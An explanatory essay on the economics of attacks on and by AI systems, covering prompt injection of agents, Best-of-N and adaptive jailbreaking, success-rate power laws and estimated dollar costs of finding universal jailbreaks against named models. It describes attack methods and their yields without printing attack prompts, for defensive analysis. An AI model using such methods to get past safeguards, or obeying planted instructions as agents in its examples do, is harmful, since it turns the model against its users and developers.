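# How attack economics change when both attacker and target are automated

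## What an attack costs and what automation changes

Research on the economics of attacks treats fraud and hacking as businesses. An attacker spends time and money on each attempt, and the gains from the successful ones have to cover the cost of the rest. For most of the history of fraud, both the attacker and the victim had to do some work. Somebody had to write the letter or make the call, and somebody else had to read or listen to it, believe it and act on it. Both kinds of labour are scarce, and that scarcity protected many people who took few precautions.

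Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now act as attacker or target. One model can write an attack, look at the result and try again. Another may be reading the victim's mail and deciding how to respond, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade a person. How far this lowers the cost of manipulation, and what defenders should spend money on, depend on a few quantities that fit into two short formulas.

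### Agents, jailbreaks and prompt injection

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment account. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes the company's "dots", agents that run all the time, each with its own computer, and work across whichever apps the user connects.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. For example, if a school's tutoring chatbot is allowed to give hints but not finished answers, a pupil who words a request so that it writes out the whole solution has jailbroken it. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, but a universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a subject area, so whoever finds it can reuse it.

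In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection a third party plants instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user who asks an AI system to research apartments, where one listing contains text meant to make the system recommend it whatever the user's criteria. If the attack works, the user ends up with a worse apartment. The potential harm grows with the agent's access. In OpenAI's other example, an agent that answers overnight email finds the user's bank statements and sends them to a stranger.

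### The attacker's accounts

The unit of effort is the attempt, one try against a target. Let n be the number of attempts and p the attack success rate, here the share of attempts that succeed. (Some experiments count the share of goals that an attacker reaches within a stated number of attempts, which gives higher figures for the same attack.) V is the value of a success to the attacker. Each attempt has a marginal cost, c. The attacker also pays a fixed cost, F, once, for example to build the software or to find an attack that works at all. Then:

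profit = n(pV − c) − F

Total spending is F + nc and the number of successes is np, so:

cost per success = F/(np) + c/p

The attack pays when V is larger than the cost per success.

In an invented example, a swindler working by hand spends $5 worth of time on each attempt and succeeds 5% of the time, so each success takes 20 attempts on average and costs $100. A program spends 5 cents on each attempt and succeeds 2% of the time, after a fixed cost of $500 spread over 100,000 attempts. Each success takes 50 attempts on average, which cost $2.50, and the fixed cost adds 25 cents for each of the 2,000 successes, for a total of $2.75. The program succeeds less than half as often as the swindler, but each success costs about a thirty-sixth as much. A victim who would yield $20 was not worth attacking by hand but now brings a profit of $17.25.

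Over 100 attempts, the same program would cost $252.50 per success, and it becomes cheaper than the swindler only after about 256 attempts. Automation therefore helps attackers who have many targets or one attack they can reuse.

A defender can raise the cost per success by changing any of the terms. Halving p, to 1%, doubles the cost to $5.50, which is still trivial. Bringing it back up to $100 by lowering p alone means letting through no more than about one attempt in 1,800. If p stays at 2%, adding a dollar to the cost of every attempt raises the cost per success to $52.75. Shutting an attack down after 1,000 attempts instead, so that the attacker has to pay the fixed cost again, raises it to $27.50. These measures would rank differently with other starting figures.

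Real attacks on models show the same split between fixed and marginal cost. *AutoRISE* (2026) presents an automated system that searches for jailbreak strategies on behalf of testers. Its two discovery runs cost $115.85 in fees for the use of models and took about 15 hours. Testing the results on one more model then cost $1 to $3. Over fifty models the discovery would come to about $2.30 each. (These are costs per model tested. The cost per success depends on p as well.)

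### Targeted and scalable attacks

In 2010 close to two billion people used the internet. Many of them neglected basic security, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm in any year. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) explains this entirely by the costs of two classes of attack. The cost of a scalable attack, such as spam, hardly depends on how many people it reaches, so doubling the recipients raises the cost by much less than double. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so doubling the victims doubles the cost. The rewards double in both cases. In a talk reported in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), Herley said that with scalable attacks "you attack everyone as often as possible."

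One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. Suppose that it just broke even. An attacker with the same $2,800 who puts an hour of work at the minimum wage into each victim reaches 386 people, so the spammer has some 900,000 times the reach. To earn as much, the targeted attacker needs

(Yₙ / Yₛ) × (Vₙ / Vₛ) ≥ Nₛ / Nₙ

where Y is the share of victims who succumb, V the average value that the attacker extracts from each, N the number of people attacked, and the subscripts n and s stand for non-scalable (targeted) and scalable. Better persuasion alone does not come close. Herley cited an experiment in which 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email (a message that imitates a trusted sender) and 72% for a personalised one. That is an improvement of 4.5 times, set against a deficit in reach of 100,000 times or more.

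The targeted attacker must therefore find rich victims, which requires wealth to be concentrated in few hands and visible from outside. It often is, but that concentration also means nearly everybody else is not worth attacking. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* reports that fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth, and attacking anyone below the average lowers the attacker's return. The paper concludes that "most users never experience most attacks," so their safety owed little to their own precautions.

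### Which premises automation removes

Herley's argument depends on three assumptions: giving attention to an individual victim takes human work, good victims are hard to identify, and access is hard to turn into money. Language models remove the need for that human work and make good victims easier to find, but much of the difficulty of turning access into money remains.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, classed "anything that can't be completely automated, or involves per-target effort" as non-scalable, including personalised phishing. With a language model, each target still takes effort, but that effort can be automated. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, put the cost of writing 1,000 personalised emails at about $10, or one cent each, though trials on real recipients have since measured fuller costs. One cent is about 700 times less than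 the hour's wage in Herley's example, but over 1,000 times more than the cost of one of the spammer's emails. Herley reckoned a spammer could afford at most $0.00002 extra per email for personalisation. At one cent, personalised emails are therefore too expensive to send as widely as spam, but they make it worthwhile to target a middle range of victims, who are worth far more than the cost of a spam email and far less than an hour of a criminal's time. Hazell expected attackers to move into this range.

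Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, made the same argument for software. They observed that attackers could attack many targets or attack a few in depth, but almost never both. Breaking into a program with 10,000 users costs less than breaking into one with 10 million, but nowhere near 1,000 times less, so attackers left obscure programs alone. Cheap automated search would change that. Even a tool that makes mistakes is good enough, because if 10% of attempts fail on flaws that don't exist, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. They conceded that some of the attacks they tried were still too expensive to run widely in 2025, but expected prices to fall.

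Picking victims is still a problem, but cheaper attempts make it easier. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a viable victim, likely both to succumb and to be worth something afterwards. If an attempt costs $5 and the prize is $100, the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. By Herley's calculation, that requires finding a visible trait that is 500 times as common among viable victims as among everyone else. At 5 cents an attempt, one success in 2,000 is enough, and the trait need be only five times as common, so a postcode or a job title might do.

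Attackers must also turn a successful manipulation into money or another gain, a step called monetisation. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves depend on "mules", people who pass the money on in a form that can't be reversed. Herley thought the real limit on password theft was the supply of mules, and that the sums at stake were much smaller than people assume. For example, a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Stealing passwords in bulk also lowers the price of each, so V falls as n rises in the formulas. Carlini and colleagues, however, expect models to raise V by working out what each victim would pay most to protect. Agents with payment accounts may also give attackers more direct access to money, but banks can still reverse the agents' transfers.

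### Four pairings of attacker and target

Hazell automates the attacker's side, as do Carlini and colleagues. The attacker and the target can each be a human or a program, which makes four cases, and applying evidence from one case to another requires an argument.

| Attacker | Target | What limits the attack | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | The attacker's working hours; the victim's attention and suspicion | The history of fraud and spam; human-written messages in phishing trials |
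| Program | Person | The victim's attention and suspicion | Phishing trials with messages that models wrote |
| Person | AI system | The attacker's working hours and skill | Human testers, rewards for reported flaws, some price estimates |
| Program | AI system | The price of computing; the defences | Laboratory tests of repeated attempts, trained attackers, tests of defences |

Herley's figures belong to the first row. Attacks in the second row were already happening outside the laboratory when Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*. They found that AI-driven attacks on people were happening on a large scale, while those on software systems were mostly research demonstrations. They expected AI to favour attackers in the short term, but thought a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage. Most of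 the experiments on manipulating AI systems belong in the last row, where neither the attacker's hours nor the victim's attention needs to be counted.

### What changes when the target is a program

An attacker can practise on a copy of an automated target that keeps no memory of the attempt, whereas a con artist gets few tries at each person, and a failed try puts that person on guard. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a trained attacker that the company built to test Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. A trained attacker is a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) have been updated, in this case by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Before committing to an attack, the model sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the victim agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's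 reasoning and actions. The model then revises the draft and tries again, several times over, so it is also an adaptive attacker, one that changes its next attempt in response to the target. Criminals do not have the same view of the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI keeps from outside users, but anyone with an account can watch what a product does.

Copies of a program are also vulnerable to the same attacks. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) studied agents that trade shares based on news. The attack they tested plants false reports instead of instructions, but its economics are the same as those of prompt injection. One post reaches every agent that reads the feed, so each additional victim costs the attacker nothing. In their tests, an injected post led an agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in buying power. Traders could react alike before there were agents.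 In April 2013, a false tweet took an estimated $136 billion off the S&P 500 share index within three minutes. But that attack required hijacking the account of the Associated Press, a news agency, whereas Wang and Saxena's attacker needs only an account of their own.

Automated victims do not all respond alike to the same attack. One type of false signal changed the decision in 91% of attempts against an agent that was about to hold its shares, but in only 12% against an agent that was about to buy. Wang and Saxena measured the decisions of individual agents. It is plausible that thousands would move together, but this is an inference from their shared feeds and similar instructions, and two copies of one model with different holdings may well make different decisions.

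The attacker's remaining advantage is that a program can often check whether an attempt worked. If the goal is to make an agent send an email, for example, software can check a test mailbox at almost no cost. Without such a signal, nobody could run 100,000 attempts unattended or train an attacker on the results. Checking costs more when success means that a model has written something harmful, because another model has to judge the text. In *AutoRISE*, the three models that judged every sample accounted for 54% to 72% of the spending.

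Automation also helps defenders, because a company that runs an agent can log everything the agent reads and does, which nobody can do for a human victim. Logging also makes some attacks harder to rehearse. For example, OpenAI uses automated monitors that can catch people testing injections on its platform before they use them on anyone. A careful attacker can avoid this by practising privately on an open-weight model, but the attack must then transfer, meaning that it must work against a different model from the one it was developed on.

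A defender can also repair every copy of an agent at once, which no public awareness campaign has done for people. When its trained attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI retrained the agent to resist them and gave the new version to all Atlas users. Because the copies are the same, both attacks and patches can spread to all of them. After a patch, the attacker has to pay the fixed cost again, so it matters how many attempts the attacker makes before the patch arrives. OpenAI still considers prompt injection, like ordinary scams, unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

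Finally, a defender can screen every step. OpenAI's dots go through a separate check before they act, and ChatGPT's agent asks the user before it completes a purchase, which again relies on limited human attention. Unlike a patch, screening costs money on every interaction, and nearly all interactions are harmless. If a check costs a tenth of a cent and one step in a million carries an attack, the defender spends $1,000 on checks for every 5-cent attempt. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many attempts the checks stop and how much a successful attack would cost the victim, which can be far more than the attacker gains.

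## Laboratory tests of repeated automated attempts

The formula for cost per success uses a single success rate, p. Researchers who let programs try hundreds or thousands of times have found that p falls as the attempts continue, because they get the model to answer the easy requests first. An attacker who keeps working on the hard ones pays more and more for each further success, and at some point should stop. That point determines how many attempts a defender has to withstand.

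### Best-of-N and the power law

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues had a program send a model random variations of the same harmful request until one worked or the program reached a set limit. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. On Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single plain request succeeded 0.6% of the time. With up to 100 variations per request, the program succeeded on 41% of the requests, and with up to 10,000 it succeeded on 78%. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, it succeeded on 89% with up to 10,000 variations. Up to 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests, or about 11 cents per success if the $9 covers the whole set.

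These models are long out of date, but the shape of the curve still matters. With N for the number of attempts, Hughes and colleagues fitted

−log(share of requests broken) = aN^(−b)

where a and b are constants that differ between models. Once most requests have broken, the left side is nearly equal to the share still unbroken, so each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks that share by the same factor. This is a power law. From the first 1,000 attempts they could forecast the final success rate, at up to 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

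Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that a power law is a strange result. If each attempt on a request succeeds with chance p, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. They found that each individual request did follow this exponential. The power law appears only in the average across requests, because a few have a tiny p and remain unbroken long after the rest.

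Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half of all requests and a 0.1% chance on the other half. Fifty attempts would succeed at least once on nearly all of the easy half but only 5% of the hard half, or 52% of requests in total. If every request had the average success rate of about 5%, 50 attempts would succeed on 92% of them. After the first 50 attempts, almost every further success has to come from the hard requests, where only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds.

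Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). This also explained why Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was an exception in the 2024 data. The program had succeeded on every request within its budget, so no very hard requests were left over, and success rose faster than a power law.

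Because some requests are easier to break than others, the share of individual attempts a defence stops can also be a misleading basis for choosing one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested two defences on Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. One stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the other 95.6%, yet an attacker with 100 attempts per request broke 12 requests out of 100 under the first and 10 under the second. If the second defence's 4.4% failure rate had applied equally to every request, 100 attempts would have broken about 99 of them. Its failures must have been concentrated on the same few requests.

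### What each further success costs

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the chance of success per attempt, θ, varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), and a small α puts θ near zero for many requests. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Assuming that each request's observed rate was its true rate gave an error of 12.04 points. At 1,000 attempts, the attacks had succeeded on 72% to 100% of requests, depending on the attack, the target and the judge. The best attack also depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on the first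 attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

The same assumption yields the attacker's costs. At the start, the density of θ is proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1). A request with chance θ survives k attempts with probability (1 − θ)^k. Multiplying the two gives the density among requests that are still unbroken after k failures, θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β+k−1). That is again a Beta distribution, with β + k in place of β, so the next attempt succeeds with chance

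α / (α + β + k)

At a marginal cost of c per attempt, the expected spending per further success is

c(α + β + k) / α

This rises in a straight line, by c/α with every failure. For an invented attacker with c = $0.02, α = 0.5 and β = 10, the figures are:

| Failures so far | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Spending per further success | Share of requests already broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | $0.42 | 0% |
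| 10 | 2.4% | $0.82 | 30% |
| 100 | 0.45% | $4.42 | 70% |
| 240 | 0.20% | $10.02 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | $40.42 | 90% |

If a success is worth V, another attempt is profitable until k reaches αV/c − α − β. For V = $10 that limit is 239.5, so the attacker gives up on a request after 240 failures. The chance of success falls with each failure, so the attacker has no reason to continue in the hope of better odds. If the cost of an attempt halves, the stopping point roughly doubles, to 490.

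The average cost per success is much lower than the cost of the last success. An attacker who follows this rule makes about 80 attempts per request, spends $1.59 and breaks 80% of requests, or about $2 per success. Continuing to 1,000 attempts would break another 10% of requests at about $20 each, twice what they are worth. Never stopping would be even worse. When α is 1 or less, as Feng and colleagues often found, so many requests are nearly unbreakable that the expected number of attempts before the first success is infinite.

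All this assumes the attacker wants one particular request answered. If thousands of requests or victims would do equally well, the cheapest plan is to try each just once, which costs 42 cents per success. Persistence makes sense only for an attacker with few good alternatives. This is Herley's distinction between targeted and scalable attacks, applied to a new setting.

Feng and colleagues also consider requests that no number of attempts can break, in which case the success rate levels off below 100%. Each failure then makes it more likely that the request is unbreakable. If a tenth of all requests were unbreakable, the attacker in the example would stop after about 160 failures instead of 240. Since the attacker can't tell which requests are unbreakable, blocking some completely also makes it give up sooner on others that are merely hard to break.

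### The dispute over the exponent

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) challenges the power law with results from 10,000 attempts on each of 400 harmful requests against two small open-weight models. Rather than staying constant, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after a few hundred. Biroli explains this with a distribution in which the logarithm of the success chance follows a bell curve across requests, with fewer extremely hard requests than in a Beta distribution. He used results from 100 attempts to forecast the share of requests still unbroken after 10,000. His forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2, while those based on the Beta distribution were off by 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other.

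Earlier work had reported that the power law eventually becomes an exponential decline. Biroli attributes this to the size of the test sets. Once a program has broken all but the hardest of 400 requests, the curve describes only that request, and the curve for any single request is exponential.

The attacker's cost per further success depends on ν, the exponent at the current number of attempts. After k failures, the next attempt has roughly a ν/k chance of succeeding, so another success costs about ck/ν. With c = $0.02 per attempt and ν fixed at 0.5, that is $40 after 1,000 failures, as in the table. If ν has risen to 2 by then, it is $10. With a rising ν, costs would still increase, but more slowly than in a straight line, so attackers would have reason to persist for longer. A defender who fitted a power law to a small test would underestimate what an attacker with a large budget could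 achieve.

Biroli also finds that, for the same average difficulty, a wide spread between easy and hard requests protects better against attackers who make many attempts and worse against those who make few. Defenders therefore need to know how many attempts to expect. Hardening the easiest requests helps most against attackers who give up early.

His case against a fixed exponent is convincing for the models he tested, but the largest had only 9 billion parameters, and nobody has yet run the same comparison on frontier models. Most of the experiments also varied the requests in a way that requires access to a model's internals. His main automated judge counted successes loosely. When people checked a sample of one model's answers, only 14% of those the judge had flagged were harmful. The forecasts still held up when he repeated them with a stricter judge.

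### Attackers that learn from refusals

Best-of-N makes each attempt independently, whereas an adaptive attacker learns from each refusal. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared adaptive and fixed methods on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. An open-weight model stripped of its safety training served as the attacker. Five judge models from different companies reviewed the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four rated harmful.

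| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search, up to three refinement steps (share of requests) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording, no feedback (share of requests) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Static disguises of the request (share of attempts) | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

Static methods now almost never work. On Fable 5, they succeeded about once in 2,800 attempts, while adaptive search succeeded once in 20 searches. A search costs more than a static attempt because it calls the attacker model, the target and a scoring model many times. But static attacks would be cheaper per success only if a search cost more than about 140 times as much as a static attempt.

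On Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, a single rewording succeeded about once in 13 tries. That was nearly as good as the more expensive search, so an attacker concerned about cost would have little reason to use the search. Franco had switched to a newer attacker model by then, which may account for part of the increase from 0.4%.

Fable 5 also gave an empty reply to 44% of attempts across the search and rewording tests. Among attempts that got an answer, adaptive search succeeded about equally often on Fable 5 (9.7%) and Opus 4.8 (10.1%). An empty reply costs the attacker as much as a refusal, so the 5.0% rate is the better guide to cost per success, even if Fable 5 is no harder to manipulate when it answers.

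Franco's tests covered only jailbreaks. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested situations closer to an agent's work, including many prompt injections. In each of 21 scenarios, the defending model had a job, such as assessing a vendor or drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker controlled part of what the defender read. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns as attacker and defender in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see the defender's earlier replies, but the defender started fresh each round.

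In the first round, the attackers won no contests against Opus or GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By the fifteenth, they had won 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. (Jain and colleagues' abstract in the listing for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0%.) Scoring only the first round would have made these defenders look almost completely safe.

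In a separate experiment on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave attackers 15 attempts each. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those that could not won none of 36. Letting the defender remember earlier rounds cut the attackers' win rate from 57% to 31% on three scenarios. A company can give its defender this kind of memory without a better model, at least where it can link the attempts to one another.

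Jain and colleagues did not record their spending, but they estimate that the 945 contests used about 110 million tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge. That averages about a million tokens and 122 rounds for each of the 108 successes, or about $5 per success at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. Much of this is a fixed cost, because attackers can reuse attacks that work. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks, 67% of replays worked on the same model, with roughly ten calls to it per success. Only 12% worked on a different model, although attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials.

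Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In a follow-up, attackers got a secret out of Opus in 30 of 60 contests, but out of GPT-5.4 in only 6 and out of Gemini in 3. When the attack relied on a false claim of authority, they won 26 of 60 against Gemini, none against Opus and one against GPT-5.4. A real attacker who knew this would attack where the defender is weakest. A defender can, with almost no effort, add a paragraph of instructions to distrust late additions that contradict the main material. This eliminated wins by false authority in two scenarios but did not reduce leaks of the secret.

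### Does early saturation conflict with the power law?

In Franco's tests, roughly half of the successful searches succeeded at the first step, and by the third step there was little left to gain. He concludes that more computing helps the attacker little. The power law seems to imply the opposite, that success keeps growing as the attacker spends more on computing.

Most of the conflict disappears because successes under a power law also come mostly early. In the Beta example, the first 10 attempts break 30% of requests, and the last 900 of 1,000 attempts break only another 20%. Hughes and colleagues found that between 53% and 71% of the requests that 10,000 attempts broke on the Claude and GPT models had already broken within 100. Franco's search stopped after three steps, so it could not show whether more requests would have slowly broken or whether successes would have reached a plateau,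 as Feng and colleagues would expect if some requests were unbreakable. Search steps also can't be compared directly with Best-of-N attempts, since each step can try several candidates.

The results of Jain and colleagues are harder to fit into either picture. Attackers won 0.3% of contests in the first round, about 1.7% of those still undecided in each of the next two rounds, and between 0.5% and 0.8% in each round after that. Under the Beta model, the first attempt always has the best odds, but in these contests the attacker was learning, so its odds rose after the first round before they fell.

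The stopping rule is less reliable for adaptive attackers than for those that try at random. A failure suggests to both that the target is hard to break, but it also gives an adaptive attacker information that improves the next attempt, so giving up at the point implied by the straight line may be too early. Against GPT-5.4, attackers won nine contests in rounds 6 to 10 and another nine in rounds 11 to 15, with no sign of slowing when the experiment ended. These data don't show where the curve flattens. Defenders who test with 15 rounds should treat the result as a lower bound on the success of an attacker who can run 100.

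### What the tests leave out

In these experiments the attacker pays only for computing. A real service may detect the attempts and close the account, and the attacker then has to pay for a new one. If 1% of attempts lead to a ban and a new account costs $5, bans add 5 cents to the expected cost of each attempt. In the Beta example, c rises from 2 to 7 cents, the attacker stops after 61 failures instead of 240, and the share of broken requests falls from 80% to 63%. Bans work even better when they also remove the attacker's record of the target's responses, but a careful attacker will keep that record elsewhere.

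Franco tested the models through their standard interface, without the filters and monitoring that a company might add in its own product. He expects those protections to lower success rates in real use. Hughes and colleagues switched off an optional safety filter on Google's models, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. Other test conditions put the attacker at a disadvantage. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the attacking models sometimes refused to attack, and no human expert helped them.

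Success rates in these tests don't measure what a success is worth to an attacker. The defenders in *Adaptive Adversaries* had no real tools, so a win means that the model wrote something forbidden, and no money moved. A jailbreak produces text, and someone has to decide whether it is useful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2, an old model from Meta, 100 times each. Every request succeeded at least once according to a test that only looks for common refusal words, but only half did according to a stricter judge. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

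Repetition makes this problem worse. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks, then 100 attempts produce at least one false success for 63% of requests, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. The early part of a measured curve is therefore more reliable than the later part, unless people check the late successes by hand, as Hughes and colleagues did.

Even a correct judge may count answers that an attacker can't use. Zhang and colleagues graded successful answers by how much practical detail they contained. With 100 attempts on Llama-3.1-8B, 67 of 100 requests succeeded, but only 24 produced specific, usable information. On another model, 22 requests succeeded and 8 produced such information; on a third, 15 succeeded and 1 did. If a third of the successes are usable, the attacker pays three times as much for each usable answer, plus the cost of identifying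 the usable ones. That cost can be high, because people who need a model's help with something dangerous often can't judge the answer.

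## Estimates of the dollar price of a jailbreak

Davies explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that a harmful project involving many exchanges with a model needs a universal jailbreak. The cost of finding one is part of the fixed cost, F, in the formulas above. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, estimated this search cost in dollars for four leading models.

### How FAR.AI prices a search

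Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software that combines them. From more than 100 million possible combinations, they tested 1,000 random ones, plus 500 picked by an experienced tester, on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area.

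Their estimate has three main factors:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

A candidate is one combination of techniques, and an attempt is one request that uses it. The price of an attempt depends on its length and the developer's published rates. The number of candidates tried depends on how common universal jailbreaks are. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the attacker tries 50 on average to find one.

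Confirming that a candidate jailbreak is reliable takes many more attempts than seeing it work once. Timm and colleagues calculate that it takes 103 attempts to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. Most candidates aren't worth that much testing, so their attacker first tries each one on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. A candidate that works 75% of the time passes this screen in 97% of cases, while one that works 20% of the time passes in 6%.

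Suppose that an attempt costs 2 cents, one candidate in ten passes the screen, and one in 50 passes both the screen and the full test. Without the screen, the attacker makes 103 attempts on each of 50 candidates and spends 103 × 50 × $0.02 = $103. With it, every candidate takes 8 attempts, and the one in ten that passes takes another 95. The average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, so the search costs 17.5 × 50 × $0.02 = $17.50.

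Timm and colleagues then multiply the cost by a factor for near-duplicates. For ten equally good jailbreaks, the factor is 1 if they have no techniques in common and 10 if they all use the same ones. They reason that ten variations on one idea amount to a single weakness. This makes sense as a measure of how exposed a model is, because one patch might stop all ten, but it looks too high as an estimate of search costs. An attacker who draws candidates at random from this pool will find one of ten near-copies just as quickly as one of ten different jailbreaks.

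### What the searches cost

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Total spending per jailbreak found was about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The table gives a fuller estimate of the cost to an attacker who wants one confirmed jailbreak in a particular area.

| Model and attacker | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber | Biological |
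|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with screen | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 | None found |
| Grok 4.5, no screen | $719 | $838 | $925 | $954 | None found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 | None found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen | $3,300 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5, either attacker | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
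| GPT-5.6 Sol, either attacker | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

Screening makes the search about 5 to 11 times cheaper. Even a screen of one to five attempts lowers the median price for Grok from $925 to between $122 and $177. The dollar figures therefore depend heavily on how sensibly the attacker spends, but the order of the four models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

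The ranking of subject areas is less consistent between estimates. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, reports that Grok's weakest area was cyber, at an average of $24 per jailbreak. In the fuller estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four areas in which Grok failed. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working in every area, but $58 is the average for jailbreaks that were universal in at least one area, and none was universal in biology.

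Choosing candidates carefully matters more than any of these adjustments. Of the 500 the experienced tester picked, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Random search needed about 16 candidates per success on Grok and 56 on Gemini, whereas the tester needed 1.3 and 2.2. At the tester's rate, an attacker spends most of the computing budget on confirming candidates, and the tester's time, which the estimate leaves out, may become the largest cost. The tester's jailbreaks also tended to work in more areas at once. But they succeeded on the same weak points that random search found, and none was universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

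The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Building one adds to the fixed cost, though perhaps not by much. The searches in *AutoRISE* cost little more than $100 in model fees, while earlier methods that trained a model for the purpose needed hundreds or thousands of hours on specialised chips. (The fees don't include the researchers' work in designing the system.)

### What the $14,200 bound means

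Timm and colleagues give a lower bound of $14,200 on the price where they found no universal jailbreak. They base it on a statistical rule of thumb that if none of n random candidates succeeds, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in n would succeed in the whole pool. After 1,000 failures, the rule gives a success rate below one in 333, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 candidates on average.

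That is an average, and some attackers will find a jailbreak sooner. If exactly one candidate in 333 works, the chance of finding one within the first 100 is 26%. The bound also assumes that the pool contains a universal jailbreak. If it doesn't, this kind of search will fail no matter how much the attacker spends.

The $14,200 bound also needs caution, because it is the same for both attackers and all four models. By the formula, it should be much smaller for an attacker who drops bad candidates after eight attempts than for one who spends 103 attempts on each, and it should vary with each model's prices. A much smaller bound seems right for Grok in biology. FAR.AI spent about $3,650 on random search against Grok, at $58 for each of 63 successes. If a fifth of that went on biology, FAR.AI spent about $730 there without a success, which supports a bound of only about $240. The $14,200 looks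 more like a common ceiling on what the test could measure than a price for any one model.

The bound also doesn't cover attackers who adapt. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack in response to the target, because running them on every request would have cost too much. Franco's adaptive search got some harmful answers out of Fable 5, but only to single requests, which is far from a universal jailbreak. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, estimates that breaking Anthropic's and OpenAI's models takes a determined expert weeks of work. At an assumed $100 an hour, three 40-hour weeks would cost $12,000.

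### How missed successes raise the price

An automated grader decided whether each answer counted as a success. When people checked 600 answers, they found that it had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures. Missed successes make a model look more expensive to break, especially when a jailbreak has to score as high as 75% to count as universal. At those error rates, a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and wouldn't count as universal. In biology the grader missed 33% of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67% on average.

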